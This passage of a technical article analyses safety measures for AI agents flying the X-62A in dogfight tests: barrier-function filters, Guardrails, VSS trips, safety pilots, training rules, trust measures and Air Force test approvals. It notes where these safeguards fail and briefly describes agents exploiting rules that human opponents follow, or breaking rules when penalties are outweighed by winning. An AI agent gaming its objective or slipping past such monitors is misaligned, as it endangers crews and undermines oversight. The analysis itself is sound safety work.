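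| Dive angle | Height lost in a 4 g pull-up | Further loss per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 100 ft | 140 ft |
| 30 degrees | 870 ft | 400 ft |
| 60 degrees | 3,060 ft | 690 ft |

No single trip altitude suits all of these dives. With one second of delay, an aircraft in the 30-degree dive must begin to recover about 1,270 feet above the floor. A trip set at that height would be about 2,500 feet too low for the 60-degree dive, but would also stop an agent flying safely level 1,200 feet above the floor. A useful altitude limit must depend on the aircraft's flight path and how hard it can pull, as well as its height.

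### Switching, latching and filtering

Run-time assurance systems also differ in what they do once they intervene. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three approaches. A switching system replaces the controller's command with a planned safety manoeuvre and then gives control back. A latched system keeps control longer, until the aircraft meets a stated condition. A filtering system changes the command just enough to keep the aircraft within its limits.

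The automatic ground collision avoidance system on many F-16s is an example of switching. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Because it works from a prediction, it avoids the problem with a fixed altitude limit.

Hobbs and colleagues also class the VSS trips as switching, but in practice a trip is closer to latching. It ends the test of the experimental controller and leaves the safety pilot flying, so the agent does not automatically regain control. This makes sense for an agent that nobody fully understands, because the pilot can recover the aircraft without the agent trying to resume what it was doing. But trips are poorly suited to flight close to a limit, where a dogfight may often take the agent.

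A filter can allow such flight to continue. One common design uses a control barrier function. Let *h* be a safety margin that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit, such as its height above a floor. The filter accepts only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is a function that equals zero at the limit and increases with the margin. In other words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. If α(*h*) is 0.5*h* per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 500 feet per second. At 100 feet it may descend at 50, and at the floor it may not descend at all. The function *h* counts as a control barrier function only if some command can always satisfy the condition.

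Among the commands that do satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to what the agent wanted. It minimises

‖*u* − *u*(agent)‖²,

which is the squared difference between the command it sends and the agent's own. If the agent's command is already acceptable, it passes through unchanged.

A command for more g doesn't change the rate of descent instantly, so a working filter needs an extended version of *h* that includes how fast the margin is changing. The aircraft also can't pull as hard as the mathematics might require. In the example above, the rule lets an aircraft 800 feet above the floor descend at 400 feet per second, the same rate as in the 30-degree dive. But a 4 g pull-up from that dive needs 870 feet, so the aircraft would go through the floor even though it had stayed within the rule until then.

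*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes a filter that, in simulation, kept an aircraft clear of another aircraft and inside a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The researchers acknowledge that the filter's formal guarantee assumes no limit on the commands. They tuned the controllers to keep commands reasonable in their simulations, but those results are not proof for cases they didn't simulate.

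### Have Leash: three layers on paper

Hobbs and colleagues examined how a filter, the VSS trips and a safety pilot would work together in Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or the Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The study comes partly from the Air Force Research Laboratory and deals with the same kind of software on the same aircraft as ACE. It describes the hazards in more detail than the public accounts of the dogfights, though it is not a safety case for ACE.

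The researchers used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts as well as for parts that break. They diagrammed every command and piece of information passing between the aircraft, crews, software and ground station. For each one, they asked what would happen if it was wrong, was missing, came too early or too late, lasted too long, or ended too soon.

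Have Leash has three layers of protection. A filter handles collision avoidance and the geofence, the VSS trips monitor the aircraft's own state, and the safety pilot backs up the filter and can take control at any time. Hobbs and colleagues count the pilot as a run-time assurance system too, and as the nondeterministic one of the three.

They identified six hazards. The right-hand column below is an inference from the job that they gave to each layer.

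| Hazard | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft or the terrain | Filter and safety pilot for other aircraft; a planned minimum altitude for terrain |
| Loss of control | VSS trips and safety pilot |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Filter and safety pilot |
| A manoeuvre violent enough to harm the pilot or the aircraft | VSS trips and safety pilot |
| Losing the test data | Checks on recording equipment |
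| Failing to carry out the planned test | Crew and ground station |

Losing data is a hazard because a flight that produces no data has to be repeated, which exposes the crew to the risk again.

The VSS trips are the main protection against only two of the six hazards. The filter handles the hazards that depend on the aircraft's position, and must do so without setting off the trips. If it commanded a hard turn to avoid hitting the lead aircraft and the turn exceeded a VSS limit on load factor, the trip would disconnect both the filter and the neural network mid-turn. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within the VSS thresholds. They do not specify how much margin it would need to keep trips rare.

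The neural network and the filter also use the same position report from the lead aircraft. If the report is wrong, the network may steer towards the lead while the filter calculates that the two aircraft are safely apart. Only the safety pilot, who can see the lead through the canopy, has an independent source for the lead's position. The analysis therefore includes three engineering requirements: both aircraft must check that reported values are reasonable, each report must contain measurements taken at the same instant, and the wingman must tolerate small delays in the updates.

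The Have Leash diagram shows a proposed design in which the pilot's request to take control goes through the same monitor that issues the automatic trips. A serious fault in that monitor could therefore weaken both protections, which is why redundancy in the monitor would matter. The X-62A may be wired differently.

Some rules in the analysis, which Hobbs and colleagues call soft safety constraints, have no automatic enforcement. For example, when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, the wingman should stay behind the lead and no higher than it, so that the safety pilot can keep the lead in sight. The wingman should also stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead flew over the previous minute, to avoid its jet wash. These rules are hard to turn into a simple trip because a brief violation may be harmless but a long one is dangerous. The researchers proposed training the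 network to follow them and leaving enforcement to the safety pilot's judgement.

The VSS limits could also be used in training. If a simulated flight ended whenever the aircraft reached a limit, the network could learn to avoid trips before it flew the real aircraft. This would make trips less frequent, but the automatic limits would still be needed, for the same reason that an altitude penalty did not keep every AlphaDogfight agent above the floor.

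The plan would also test the filter separately from the network. On some flights, a scripted controller would fly towards the geofence or the lead aircraft, so that engineers could see whether the filter worked without waiting for the network to make a mistake.

### Guardrails: a filter in flight

Singletary and colleagues tested their filter, Guardrails, on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew 14 test points over five flights, with instructions to try to break the limits. The tests took place a year after the dogfights, so Guardrails was not one of the protections in 2023.

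Guardrails mixes two commands:

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*(pilot) + λ*u*(backup).

The backup command comes from a planned safety manoeuvre. The weight λ is

λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*)),

where β is a positive number that sets how close to a limit the system begins to intervene. Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control. Halfway between the two, if the pilot asks for 0.5 g and the backup for 1.5 g, the aircraft receives a command for 1 g.

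To find the margin *h* in this formula, Guardrails repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre immediately, and takes the smallest margin along that path. The aircraft must also be able to complete the manoeuvre within a set time. Measuring the margin along the predicted path deals with the earlier altitude problem. An aircraft in level flight 1,000 feet above the floor has a margin of 1,000 feet. At the same height in the 30-degree dive, with an immediate 4 g pull-up as the backup, its margin is only about 130 feet.

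The backup maneuver Singletary and colleagues used was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. It leads away from a geofence and stops a climb or descent. For load factor, they used a simpler method and limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g. They did this partly to avoid setting off the VSS trips, so Guardrails was an inner layer, with the trips still in place around it.

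For the altitude test, the researchers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits throughout. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and it fell quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit. While the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently as control shifted between pilot and backup. A stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing but taken more control from the pilot.

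The geofence tests were harder for the system because it had to coordinate roll and load factor. In one, the aircraft turned until it was flying alongside the fence, and the pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it. Guardrails held λ close to 1 and the aircraft stayed parallel to the boundary. In another, the pilot turned hard towards the fence with the nose low, reached the altitude floor at about the same time and pulled up hard to avoid it. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but capped the command at 4 g. One test lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break all the limits.

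Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the small load-factor overshoots appear in three of the tests they illustrate. To prevent these overshoots, they suggest either setting the cap a little lower, which is the same as the margin in the load-factor example, or using a more realistic model of how the aircraft responds.

### What the guarantee covers

Guardrails comes with a mathematical proof that the aircraft cannot leave the safe region. In outline, the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft inside the region if it starts there, and Guardrails hands over fully to the backup at the region's edge. The proof doesn't depend on what the pilot or agent commands, which makes the approach attractive for software that engineers can't inspect.

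The Guardrails guarantee applies to a simplified model of the X-62A, which will stay within its limits if it starts in a position from which the backup manoeuvre works. Singletary and colleagues treated the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip. They assumed that roll rate and load factor follow commands with a simple lag, that gravity and the load factor are the only accelerations, and that there is no wind. They left out the airspeed equation because Guardrails did not control airspeed.

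Airspeed may be a more serious difference between the simplified aircraft and the real one than the load-factor overshoots. The X-62A lost speed rapidly during some of the tests, and the researchers suggest limits on angle of attack and pitch as future work. A wing can't produce as much lift at low speed, so an aircraft that has slowed enough may be unable to perform the backup manoeuvre on which the proof relies. The model can't represent this because it allows the aircraft to reach any commanded load factor at any speed.

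Singletary and colleagues reply that flight control normally uses simplified models, and that similar filters have worked on drones, walking robots and hopping robots with even cruder models. Other theoretical work gives conditions under which safety in a simple model carries over approximately to the full system. That is a good reason to expect such filters to work on aircraft, but someone still has to show that a particular aircraft meets those conditions throughout the envelope in which it will fly. The 14 test points over two weeks cover only part of that envelope.

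The flights also tested Guardrails with a human pilot, not an agent. A pilot ordered to try to break the limits is a demanding test, and the mathematics is the same whoever is flying. But an agent may change its commands fifty times a second, and it may have learned to fly in a simulator without a filter. When the aircraft stops responding as expected near a limit, such an agent could react in ways a human would not. Hobbs and colleagues planned for this in Have Leash by comparing networks trained with and without the filter.

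### What the trips do not detect

The VSS trips on the X-62A have a narrower task than either Have Leash's filter or Guardrails. According to Hobbs and colleagues, they monitor only the aircraft's own state, such as its angle of attack, sideslip and speed. The variables they list do not include position or distance to the ground or another aircraft. Some of the X-62A's 200 or more limits may cover altitude, but an aircraft can leave its permitted airspace, fly through jet wash or act on a false position for its opponent without exceeding any of the listed limits.

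The X-62A can also collide with another aircraft while well inside its flight envelope. When two jets fly straight towards each other at 1 g, their angles of attack and load factors don't indicate the danger. The jets in the 2023 dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other. If the reported 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, two jets on a collision course at that distance would have had 1.1 seconds left. A 4 g pull-up at that moment would have raised the X-62A by about 60 feet, little more than its own length, even if the load factor had built up instantly.

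Gray told The Air Current that all of these tests were "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16. The trips can support that judgement for loss of control and overloading, but for collisions the judgement had to depend on the flying rules and the safety pilots.

VISTA had flown near other aircraft under similar arrangements in 2015, when a Test Pilot School project called Have Raider used it to test a conventional autopilot that joined formation with another aircraft. VISTA carried an automatic air collision avoidance system for those flights, but Hobbs and colleagues report that the system only recorded when it would have intervened. The safety pilot was the main protection against a collision.

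## Safety pilots and the flying rules the agents had to obey

People were also largely responsible for preventing a collision in the September 2023 dogfights. The safety pilots could take control from an agent at any time, but in a head-on pass they might not be able to do so soon enough. They therefore also relied on flying rules and careful planning to keep the two jets out of positions from which nobody could recover.

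### The safety pilot's job

A safety pilot is aboard whenever experimental software flies the X-62A through the VSS, according to Calspan. In VISTA's earlier work, this pilot sat in the rear cockpit. An older FlightGlobal article about the Test Pilot School adds that the rear-seat pilot managed the simulation system's setup and had a repeater showing the front seat's head-up display. The rear throttle automatically tracks the throttle setting, so the lever is presumably in the right place when a pilot takes over.

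The public accounts of ACE don't describe the routine of a flight, but the safety pilot probably took off, flew to the test area, put the aircraft in the starting position for each test point and engaged the agent, then took back control and flew home. While the agent was flying, the safety pilot had to watch for hazards the automatic trips might miss, such as the other aircraft, the ground, clouds and the edge of the permitted airspace.

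Defense News reports that two pilots were aboard for the September 2023 dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that in May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat, with a single safety pilot behind him. That flight had one fewer trained person watching the agent. From the back seat, the safety pilot also had a poorer view straight ahead, where the opponent is in a nose-to-nose pass.

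Kohler writes that the safety pilots had an "independent ability to disengage the AI" and mentions a safety switch, but doesn't explain how the switch is wired. It is therefore unclear whether the switch shares any parts with the automatic trips, as it would have in the Have Leash design.

### Four ways to stop an agent

Reports about the flights often blur four different events:

| Event | What starts it | What it indicates |
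|---|---|---|
| Pilot takeover | A safety pilot disengages the agent | The pilot was unhappy with what the agent was doing, or expected to be |
| Automatic trip | A monitored quantity reaches a VSS limit | The aircraft got close to the edge of its test envelope, perhaps harmlessly |
| Planned end of a test point | The crew finishes the planned manoeuvre | Nothing went wrong |
| Stop under the training rules | Someone calls "knock it off" or "terminate" | Anything from a completed exercise to a dangerous situation |

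The two calls in the last row come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), its manual for practice combat. "Knock it off" ends the whole exercise. Pilots use it when a dangerous situation is developing, an unexpected aircraft interferes or someone loses track of what is happening. "Terminate" ends one fight within an exercise when safety is not in question. Pilots use it for routine endings and when an aircraft has gone below the minimum altitude or inside the minimum distance without creating a danger.

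An agent that receives only numbers about the two aircraft can't receive a radio call, so the crew would presumably have to stop it. A safety pilot then takes the controls, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong. A safety pilot also takes over after an automatic trip, without having touched the switch.

Kohler reports that the test pilots did not have to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. Strictly, this rules out only takeovers that the pilots initiated. Defense News reports that the pilots never had to take over flying, which may also rule out automatic safety trips. Neither account gives the number of fights that ended early because someone called a stop.

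### What the training rules require

The Air Force issued the manual on 29 November 2022, two days before the AI flights began. Its rules apply to practice combat in general. A test team can set stricter limits, and the limits for ACE are not public. These are the rules that matter most in a daytime fight between two fighters:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Distance between aircraft | At least 500 feet; 1,000 feet at night, in poor weather or for some student training |
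| Altitude | At least 5,000 feet above the ground for unrestricted manoeuvring |
| Weather | At least 2,000 feet vertically and 1 nautical mile horizontally from cloud, with 5 nautical miles' visibility and a visible horizon |
| Passing head-on | Each aircraft keeps to the right unless that would make their paths cross; the one with its nose higher tries to go above |
| Gun attacks from ahead | Stop before the aircraft are within 9,000 feet of each other |
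| Losing sight of the opponent | An attacker turns away from the opponent's last known position; a defender who has also lost track of the fight flies predictably |

"From ahead" here means within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose. Pilots must also assume that their opponent hasn't seen them and may act unpredictably.

Software can check distance, altitude and the angle of an attack from the agent's data. The weather rule is harder to check, because a data link that reports the opponent's position doesn't report clouds. The rule about losing sight is also hard to apply to an agent. With a working link, the agent always has its opponent's approximate position, even when a human pilot would have lost sight of it. If the link fails, the agent may have no information about the opponent, and the safety pilot has to decide what to do.

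Every head-on hit that Heron's agent scored in the AlphaDogfight Trials would have broken the 9,000-foot limit on head-on gun attacks, because the simulated gun worked only between 500 and 3,000 feet. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) explains that the agent took advantage of safety rules that its human opponent was following. The pilot manoeuvred for a shot from behind and didn't take head-on shots even when they were available. The agent therefore won 5–0 partly because the pilot was following rules that it was not.

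### Getting agents to follow the rules

Defense News reports that the agents in the trials had not yet been trained to follow combat training rules, so the ACE teams had to add those rules before anyone could fly with the agents.

According to a Defense Department update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level*, the team developed new ways to train and test agents for compliance with the flight envelope, collision avoidance, the training rules, and restrictions on where and when to fire. It did this "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that nobody could yet prove mathematically that an agent would comply. The update does not describe the training methods in detail.

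The obvious way to train an agent to follow a rule is to subtract points whenever it breaks the rule, as PHANG-MAN's developers did for flying too low. Choosing how many points to subtract is difficult. If a win is worth 100 points and coming within 500 feet of the opponent loses the agent 10, an agent that maximises its score will break the rule whenever doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A much larger penalty makes this less likely, but the agent may then stay too far away to ever get into a firing position.

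Penalties can't guarantee compliance, so the teams also had to check what the agents did. Valpiani told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that they first checked compliance in simulation and then assessed the same behaviour in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that testing moved to the air only when simulations showed that the AI was routinely safe. Neither account gives a pass mark or the number of violations in simulation. In flight, the Johns Hopkins software that ran the agents implemented the training rules, and data links let the crew and the ground team follow the fight.

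The War Zone says the X-62A's safety trips included code to help avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft. If so, the safety pilots had more automatic help against collisions than the published examples of VSS limits suggest. But the article also describes the trips as part of the agents, whereas Calspan and Gray describe them as separate. The article may have combined the VSS trips with the software that applied the training rules. A collision check inside the agent would be much weaker protection than one outside it, because a fault in the agent could also disable the check.

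The War Zone also quotes an unidentified speaker in DARPA's video as saying there were "no violations of the training rules" during the test campaign. This is a stronger claim than saying the safety pilots never took over, because an agent can break a rule without alarming anyone. But the closest reported approach in the 2023 dogfights was 2,000 feet, four times the usual minimum, so the flights did not test how well the agents would respect that minimum when going slightly closer would give them a good shot.

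### From simulated opponents to a real F-16

The Aviationist reports that in December 2022, the ACE agents had to keep the X-62A inside real airspace boundaries while fighting simulated opponents. Because the opponents were simulated, the team could test how the agents flew and whether they respected the boundaries without risking a collision with a second crewed aircraft. After another test period in April 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks in September.

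Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said in DARPA's video that the X-62A defended in the first of those fights, attacked in the next, and then met the F-16 nose to nose. Some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage, and the later ones included vertical manoeuvres.

This order gave the agent control over the distance between the aircraft only gradually. When the X-62A is defending, the human pilot behind it largely decides how close to get and can break off. The jets also approach each other slowly. An attacker overtaking at 50 miles per hour takes 27 seconds to close a 2,000-foot gap. When the agent attacks, it chooses how fast to close in, and the human has to look backwards to see it. An agent like Shield AI's early version, which pilots found too aggressive in its approach, would presumably cause the most concern here. In a nose-to-nose pass, the two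 aircraft's speeds add together, and both crews have very little time to react.

By May 2024 the aircraft were flying even closer together. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reports that the X-62A, with Kendall aboard, and a human-piloted F-16 came within 1,000 feet of each other. The Air Force release on DVIDS (2024), the military's media service, mentions only a "simulated threat". Both accounts can be right if the F-16 played the enemy, but anyone reading only the release could easily think there was no second aircraft.

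### How much time a human has

Reports differ on whether the 1,200 miles per hour given for the closest approach was the speed of each jet or the speed at which they closed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Up to Speed* (2024) says the aircraft flew at one another at 1,200 miles per hour, which suggests a closing speed. Defense News gives it as the speed of the jets, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says they flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound.

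The figure of 1,200 miles per hour is much more plausible as a closing speed than as the speed of one jet. A jet flying that fast in a level 5 g turn would trace a circle more than seven miles across, which is far too wide for a dogfight. At 550 miles per hour, the circle would be about a mile and a half across. Copp reports that Kendall's flight reached more than 550 miles per hour and 5 g, and two jets meeting head-on at 550 would close at 1,100.

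A safety pilot can do almost nothing to prevent a collision when the jets are 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour, because they would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. (If each jet had been flying at 1,200 miles per hour, it would have taken less than 0.6 seconds.) Kendall has said that even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, according to DefenseScoop. If a safety pilot needs half a second to notice a collision course and take control, a 4 g pull-up in the remaining 0.6 seconds would raise the X-62A by about 20 feet.

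In a head-on pass with both jets flying at 600 miles per hour, an aircraft in a 4 g turn needs about 2.8 seconds to move 500 feet to one side, even if it is already banked and reaches 4 g instantly. The safety pilot also needs time to react and take control. If that takes one second, the pilot must decide while the jets are still about 6,700 feet apart. If the F-16's pilot turns away at the same time, each aircraft has to move only 250 feet, and the distance drops to about 5,200 feet. At the 9,000-foot limit on head-on gun attacks, the jets are 5.1 seconds from a collision, which leaves a second or two to spare in either case.

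However, the jets may never have been on a collision course. If 2,000 feet was the gap between them as they passed, the agent would have had to turn towards the F-16 to hit it. The table gives the time from the start of such a turn to a collision, assuming both jets fly at 600 miles per hour and the F-16 keeps going straight. It leaves out the time the X-62A needs to roll into the turn.

| Planned gap when passing | Agent turns at 4 g | Agent turns at 9 g |
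|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 2.8 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 1,000 feet | 4.0 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| 2,000 feet | 5.7 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

With a 2,000-foot gap, both crews would have at least four seconds to notice the turn and get out of the way. Planning the pass well therefore matters more than a safety pilot's unusually fast reactions. But planners can set the gap only for the first pass, because they choose where the aircraft start. After that, both aircraft are turning hard, and the next pass depends on what the agent and the human each decide.

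The F-16's pilot was a valuable extra safeguard, able to see the X-62A and turn away whatever the agent did. Keeping to the right works best if both aircraft do it, so the human had to watch which way the agent went. Separating the aircraft by altitude helps less, because pilots can no longer rely on their assigned altitude blocks once they start manoeuvring by sight. Above 5,000 feet, the training rules require at least 1,000 feet between the blocks of aircraft that can't yet see each other.

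### Measuring pilots' trust

A safety pilot has to keep watching the agent, but ACE's researchers also wanted to know when pilots would stop watching and leave the flying to the software.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an agent that was flying their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and measured their mental workload and task performance. They found three possible signs of trust that they could measure during the flight: whether pilots disengaged the agent, how often they checked on it, and how hard they were working. They validated these measures against the pilots' own ratings of trust, but left to later work the question of whether the pilots trusted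 the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

In the University of Iowa's L-29 flights, a safety pilot moved the controls to carry out the AI's commands, according to *Automating Flight Control*. If the test subjects knew this, some of the trust they showed may have been trust in the safety pilot. DARPA also held a trust experiment in simulators in January 2023 and planned further flights in the X-62A, which an agent could fly directly.

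*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. The participants flew live combat manoeuvres in which the agents' control was only simulated. With the system running, the pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. This shows that a change in the cockpit can raise trust without making the agent safer.

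Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system depended partly on whether it avoided unnecessary interventions and flew its escape manoeuvres as the pilots would have. A system could do both and still fail to prevent some crashes.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, sets out what a researcher would need to know to tell whether a pilot's trust is justified. Call the agent's actual chance of doing a task successfully *P*(auto), the pilot's estimate of that chance *P*(trust), and the pilot's own chance of success *P*(man). A pilot trusts the agent too much if

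*P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto),

and too little if both inequalities are reversed. For example, a pilot who would succeed 95% of the time, and who believes that the agent succeeds 99% of the time, will leave the task to it. If the agent really succeeds only 90% of the time, that is a mistake. Eye tracking and questionnaires can help to estimate *P*(trust), but they give no information about *P*(auto), which someone has to measure by testing the agent.

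Taylor, who works for the company SoarTech, also describes a virtual-reality cockpit that showed pilots the agent's assessment of whether it was winning, its estimated chance of victory over the next 30 seconds, and warnings of upcoming hard manoeuvres. Pilots liked the first feature. The estimated chance of victory was difficult to compute, and Taylor notes that it would be useful only if reliable. To correct a pilot's trust in the agent, such a display must sometimes reduce that trust.

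Copp reports that after about an hour in the front seat of the X-62A in May 2024, Kendall said he would trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said that humans would always oversee their use. The weapons on the X-62A were simulated, and Kendall could not have learned from one smooth flight how often the agent would make a bad decision.

The number of times pilots disengage an agent is an ambiguous measure of how well it flies. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) proposed measuring flight hours per disengagement, much as companies testing self-driving cars measure miles per disengagement. But a pilot may leave an agent engaged because it is flying well, or because the pilot has not noticed that it is flying badly. A safety pilot who trusts the agent too much would increase the hours per disengagement while making the flight more dangerous.

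## Flight releases and safety reviews: how such flights are authorised

Before a safety pilot could engage an agent on the X-62A, the Air Force had to decide separately whether the aircraft was airworthy with the experimental equipment and software aboard, and whether the planned test was safe enough to fly. Careful test planning is little help if new wiring might start a fire, so a U.S. Air Force bulletin on airworthiness risk requires engineers to assess that risk even if the test also goes through a safety review.

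Kohler's announcement of the dogfights doesn't mention the X-62A's flight release or safety plan. The general rules are public, but anything about how they applied to ACE is an inference from them and from officials' remarks.

Department of the Air Force Instruction 62-601 (2024) sets airworthiness policy for all the department's aircraft. Two Air Force Test Center instructions also apply at test sites such as Edwards. Instruction 62-602 (2025) explains how to approve aircraft modified for testing. Instruction 91-202 (2022) covers the safety of the tests themselves, and the 412th Test Wing (2023), which is responsible for testing at Edwards, adds local detail.

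| Rules | Editions that applied in 2022–2024 |
|---|---|
| Airworthiness policy (62-601) | 10 June 2022, amended 5 April 2024 |
| Airworthiness at test sites (62-602) | 1 September 2020 |
| Test safety review (91-202) | 13 November 2018, replaced 23 November 2022 |
| Test safety review at Edwards (supplement to 91-202) | 16 February 2023 |

The first AI flights took place about a week after the 2022 edition of the test safety instruction came out, so reviewers had probably approved the plan for them under the 2018 edition. The details below come from the 2022 edition, which was in force for the dogfights of September 2023.

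### From hazard analysis to flight release

A T-2 modification is a temporary change to an aircraft for testing. Suppose that engineers want to install a computer that lets outside software steer a jet. Under the Air Force Test Center's 2020 instruction, the approval would go roughly like this:

| Step | Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | List the hazards that the change could create, starting before the design is final | A modification engineer completes the form and the Modification Engineering Authority approves it |
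| Relevance | Decide whether the change affects airworthiness | A Test Center chief engineer |
| Comparison with criteria | Record any section of MIL-HDBK-516C that the change fails to meet, and the precautions that reduce the risk | The chief engineer signs and the director of engineering approves |
| Installation and ground tests | Update the record if the results call for it | The chief engineer and the director sign any new version |
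| Remaining risk | Accept whatever risk the precautions do not remove | The authority named in the test safety rules |
| Flight release | Decide whether the aircraft's current Military Flight Release covers the change | The chief engineer decides, and the director approves any new release |

MIL-HDBK-516C is the US Defense Department's handbook of airworthiness criteria. An aircraft can still fly if it fails to meet one of them. The Department of the Air Force expects such failures during developmental testing and treats each one as a sign of a possible hazard. Engineers must either remove the hazard or have the right official accept the risk, and they must agree on suitable operating limits with the testers.

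If a learned agent failed to meet a criterion because nobody could trace requirements through its network, the chief engineer could record the failure and list the precautions against it, such as the safety trips and the safety pilot. The aircraft could then fly with the traceability problem unsolved.

If a change doesn't affect airworthiness, the chief engineer can also end the process early by signing the hazard form. The change then goes ahead under the test site's ordinary rules for modifications. The director of engineering learns of such changes in an annual report.

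If the change does affect airworthiness, the chief engineer scores its hazards, which helps determine whether the Test Center can approve the change itself. "Reportable" changes go to the chief engineer for that type of aircraft, who is outside the Test Center and may require a different process. The score already accounts for precautions, so the X-62A's trips and safety pilot could have made the flights safer and also kept approval within the Test Center, with people who knew the aircraft well.

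Some changes to test aircraft follow a different route, in which the office in charge of the aircraft type directs the modification itself and supplies any release it needs. The upgrade that gave the X-62A its new simulation system and SACS could have followed either route.

### Releases and type certificates

The Air Force has two main kinds of airworthiness approval. A Military Type Certificate is for a design that substantially meets its airworthiness criteria, usually with only low or medium remaining risks. A Military Flight Release is for a design that carries more risk than a mature aircraft should. The Department of the Air Force intends releases for temporary activities such as flight testing, and each one expires.

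| | Military Type Certificate | Military Flight Release |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about the design | Substantially meets its approved criteria | Falls short of the standard for a type certificate |
| Usual purpose | Regular service | Testing and other temporary activities |
| Duration | Up to the design's service life limit | Limited to suit the activity and the accepted risk |

According to another U.S. Air Force bulletin, both kinds of approval set out the aircraft's configuration, restrictions, approved manuals, intended use and accepted risks. If a release for the X-62A listed a safety pilot and the VSS trips among its conditions, it would not cover the same agent flying the same jet without them.

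The Air Force can release a damaged aircraft for a single flight, for example to get it somewhere for repair. Engineers still have to assess the risk, and someone has to accept it. Such a release does not show that the damage is acceptable in service, and a release for an aircraft carrying an experimental agent is just as limited.

### How a test safety review works

Even if an aircraft is airworthy, the test itself must be approved. Under the Air Force Test Center's safety instruction, the team proposing the test writes a safety plan, independent reviewers examine it, and a commander decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

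The plan focuses on hazards that the test creates. It usually excludes bird strikes and collisions with passing aircraft, because every flight carries those risks, but includes them if the test makes them more likely. Reviewers must also consider the hazards of testing a new system for the first time, since nobody yet knows what its normal operation looks like.

For each of these hazards, the team writes a test hazard analysis. ACE's own analyses might have looked quite different, but one for a head-on pass could have contained the following:

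| Part of the analysis | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent turns towards the F-16 |
| Causes | A fault in the agent, or a wrong position report from the data link |
| Effect | A collision, with the loss of both aircraft and their crews |
| Controls | A wide planned gap between the jets; simulation checks on the agent; easier engagements first |
| Corrective actions | The safety pilot takes over and turns away; the F-16 turns away too |

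Controls make the hazard less likely, while corrective actions keep it from causing an accident. A close head-on pass leaves almost no time for corrective action, so the team has to rely mainly on controls.

The Test Center also ranks precautions. Testers should first try to design the test so that the hazard can't arise, then change the method to reduce the risk. Safety devices come next, followed by warnings and instruments. Procedures and training come last, for cases where changing the design or the method is impractical.

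Using simulated opponents in December 2022 fits the top of this ranking. The gradual move from defensive fights to nose-to-nose passes was a change of method. The VSS trips are a safety device, and the training rules are procedures. As the tests became more like a real dogfight, the team had to rely more on the lower-ranked precautions.

Reviewers must have no personal stake in the test's success and must have played no more than a limited part in writing the plan. A government employee outside the test organisation's control chairs the review board. The commander who will approve the test should normally not attend the board's meeting, to avoid influencing its judgement. If the reviewers can't agree on the risk, the chair decides, and the summary sent to the commander must record the disagreement.

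The board must include at least one reviewer with relevant technical knowledge and one with experience of operating similar systems. The instruction lists more than a dozen other specialists the chair can call on, including experts in lasers, explosives and airfield management. It doesn't list a specialist in machine learning, though the chair could bring one in as a technical reviewer. The chair's choice of reviewers would therefore have had a large effect on how closely the board examined the agents themselves.

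### What "low risk" means

The "low risk" Gray mentioned to The Air Current is also a formal rating. The Air Force Test Center gives it to tests that carry "little/no greater risk than normal operations" once all precautions are in place.

Reviewers reach the rating by judging how bad an accident could be and how likely it is during the test:

| Chance of the accident | Death or loss of an aircraft | Severe injury or damage | Minor injury or damage | Superficial injury or damage |
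|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 1% to 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 0.1% to 1% | High | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| One in a million to 0.1% | Medium | Low | Negligible | Negligible |
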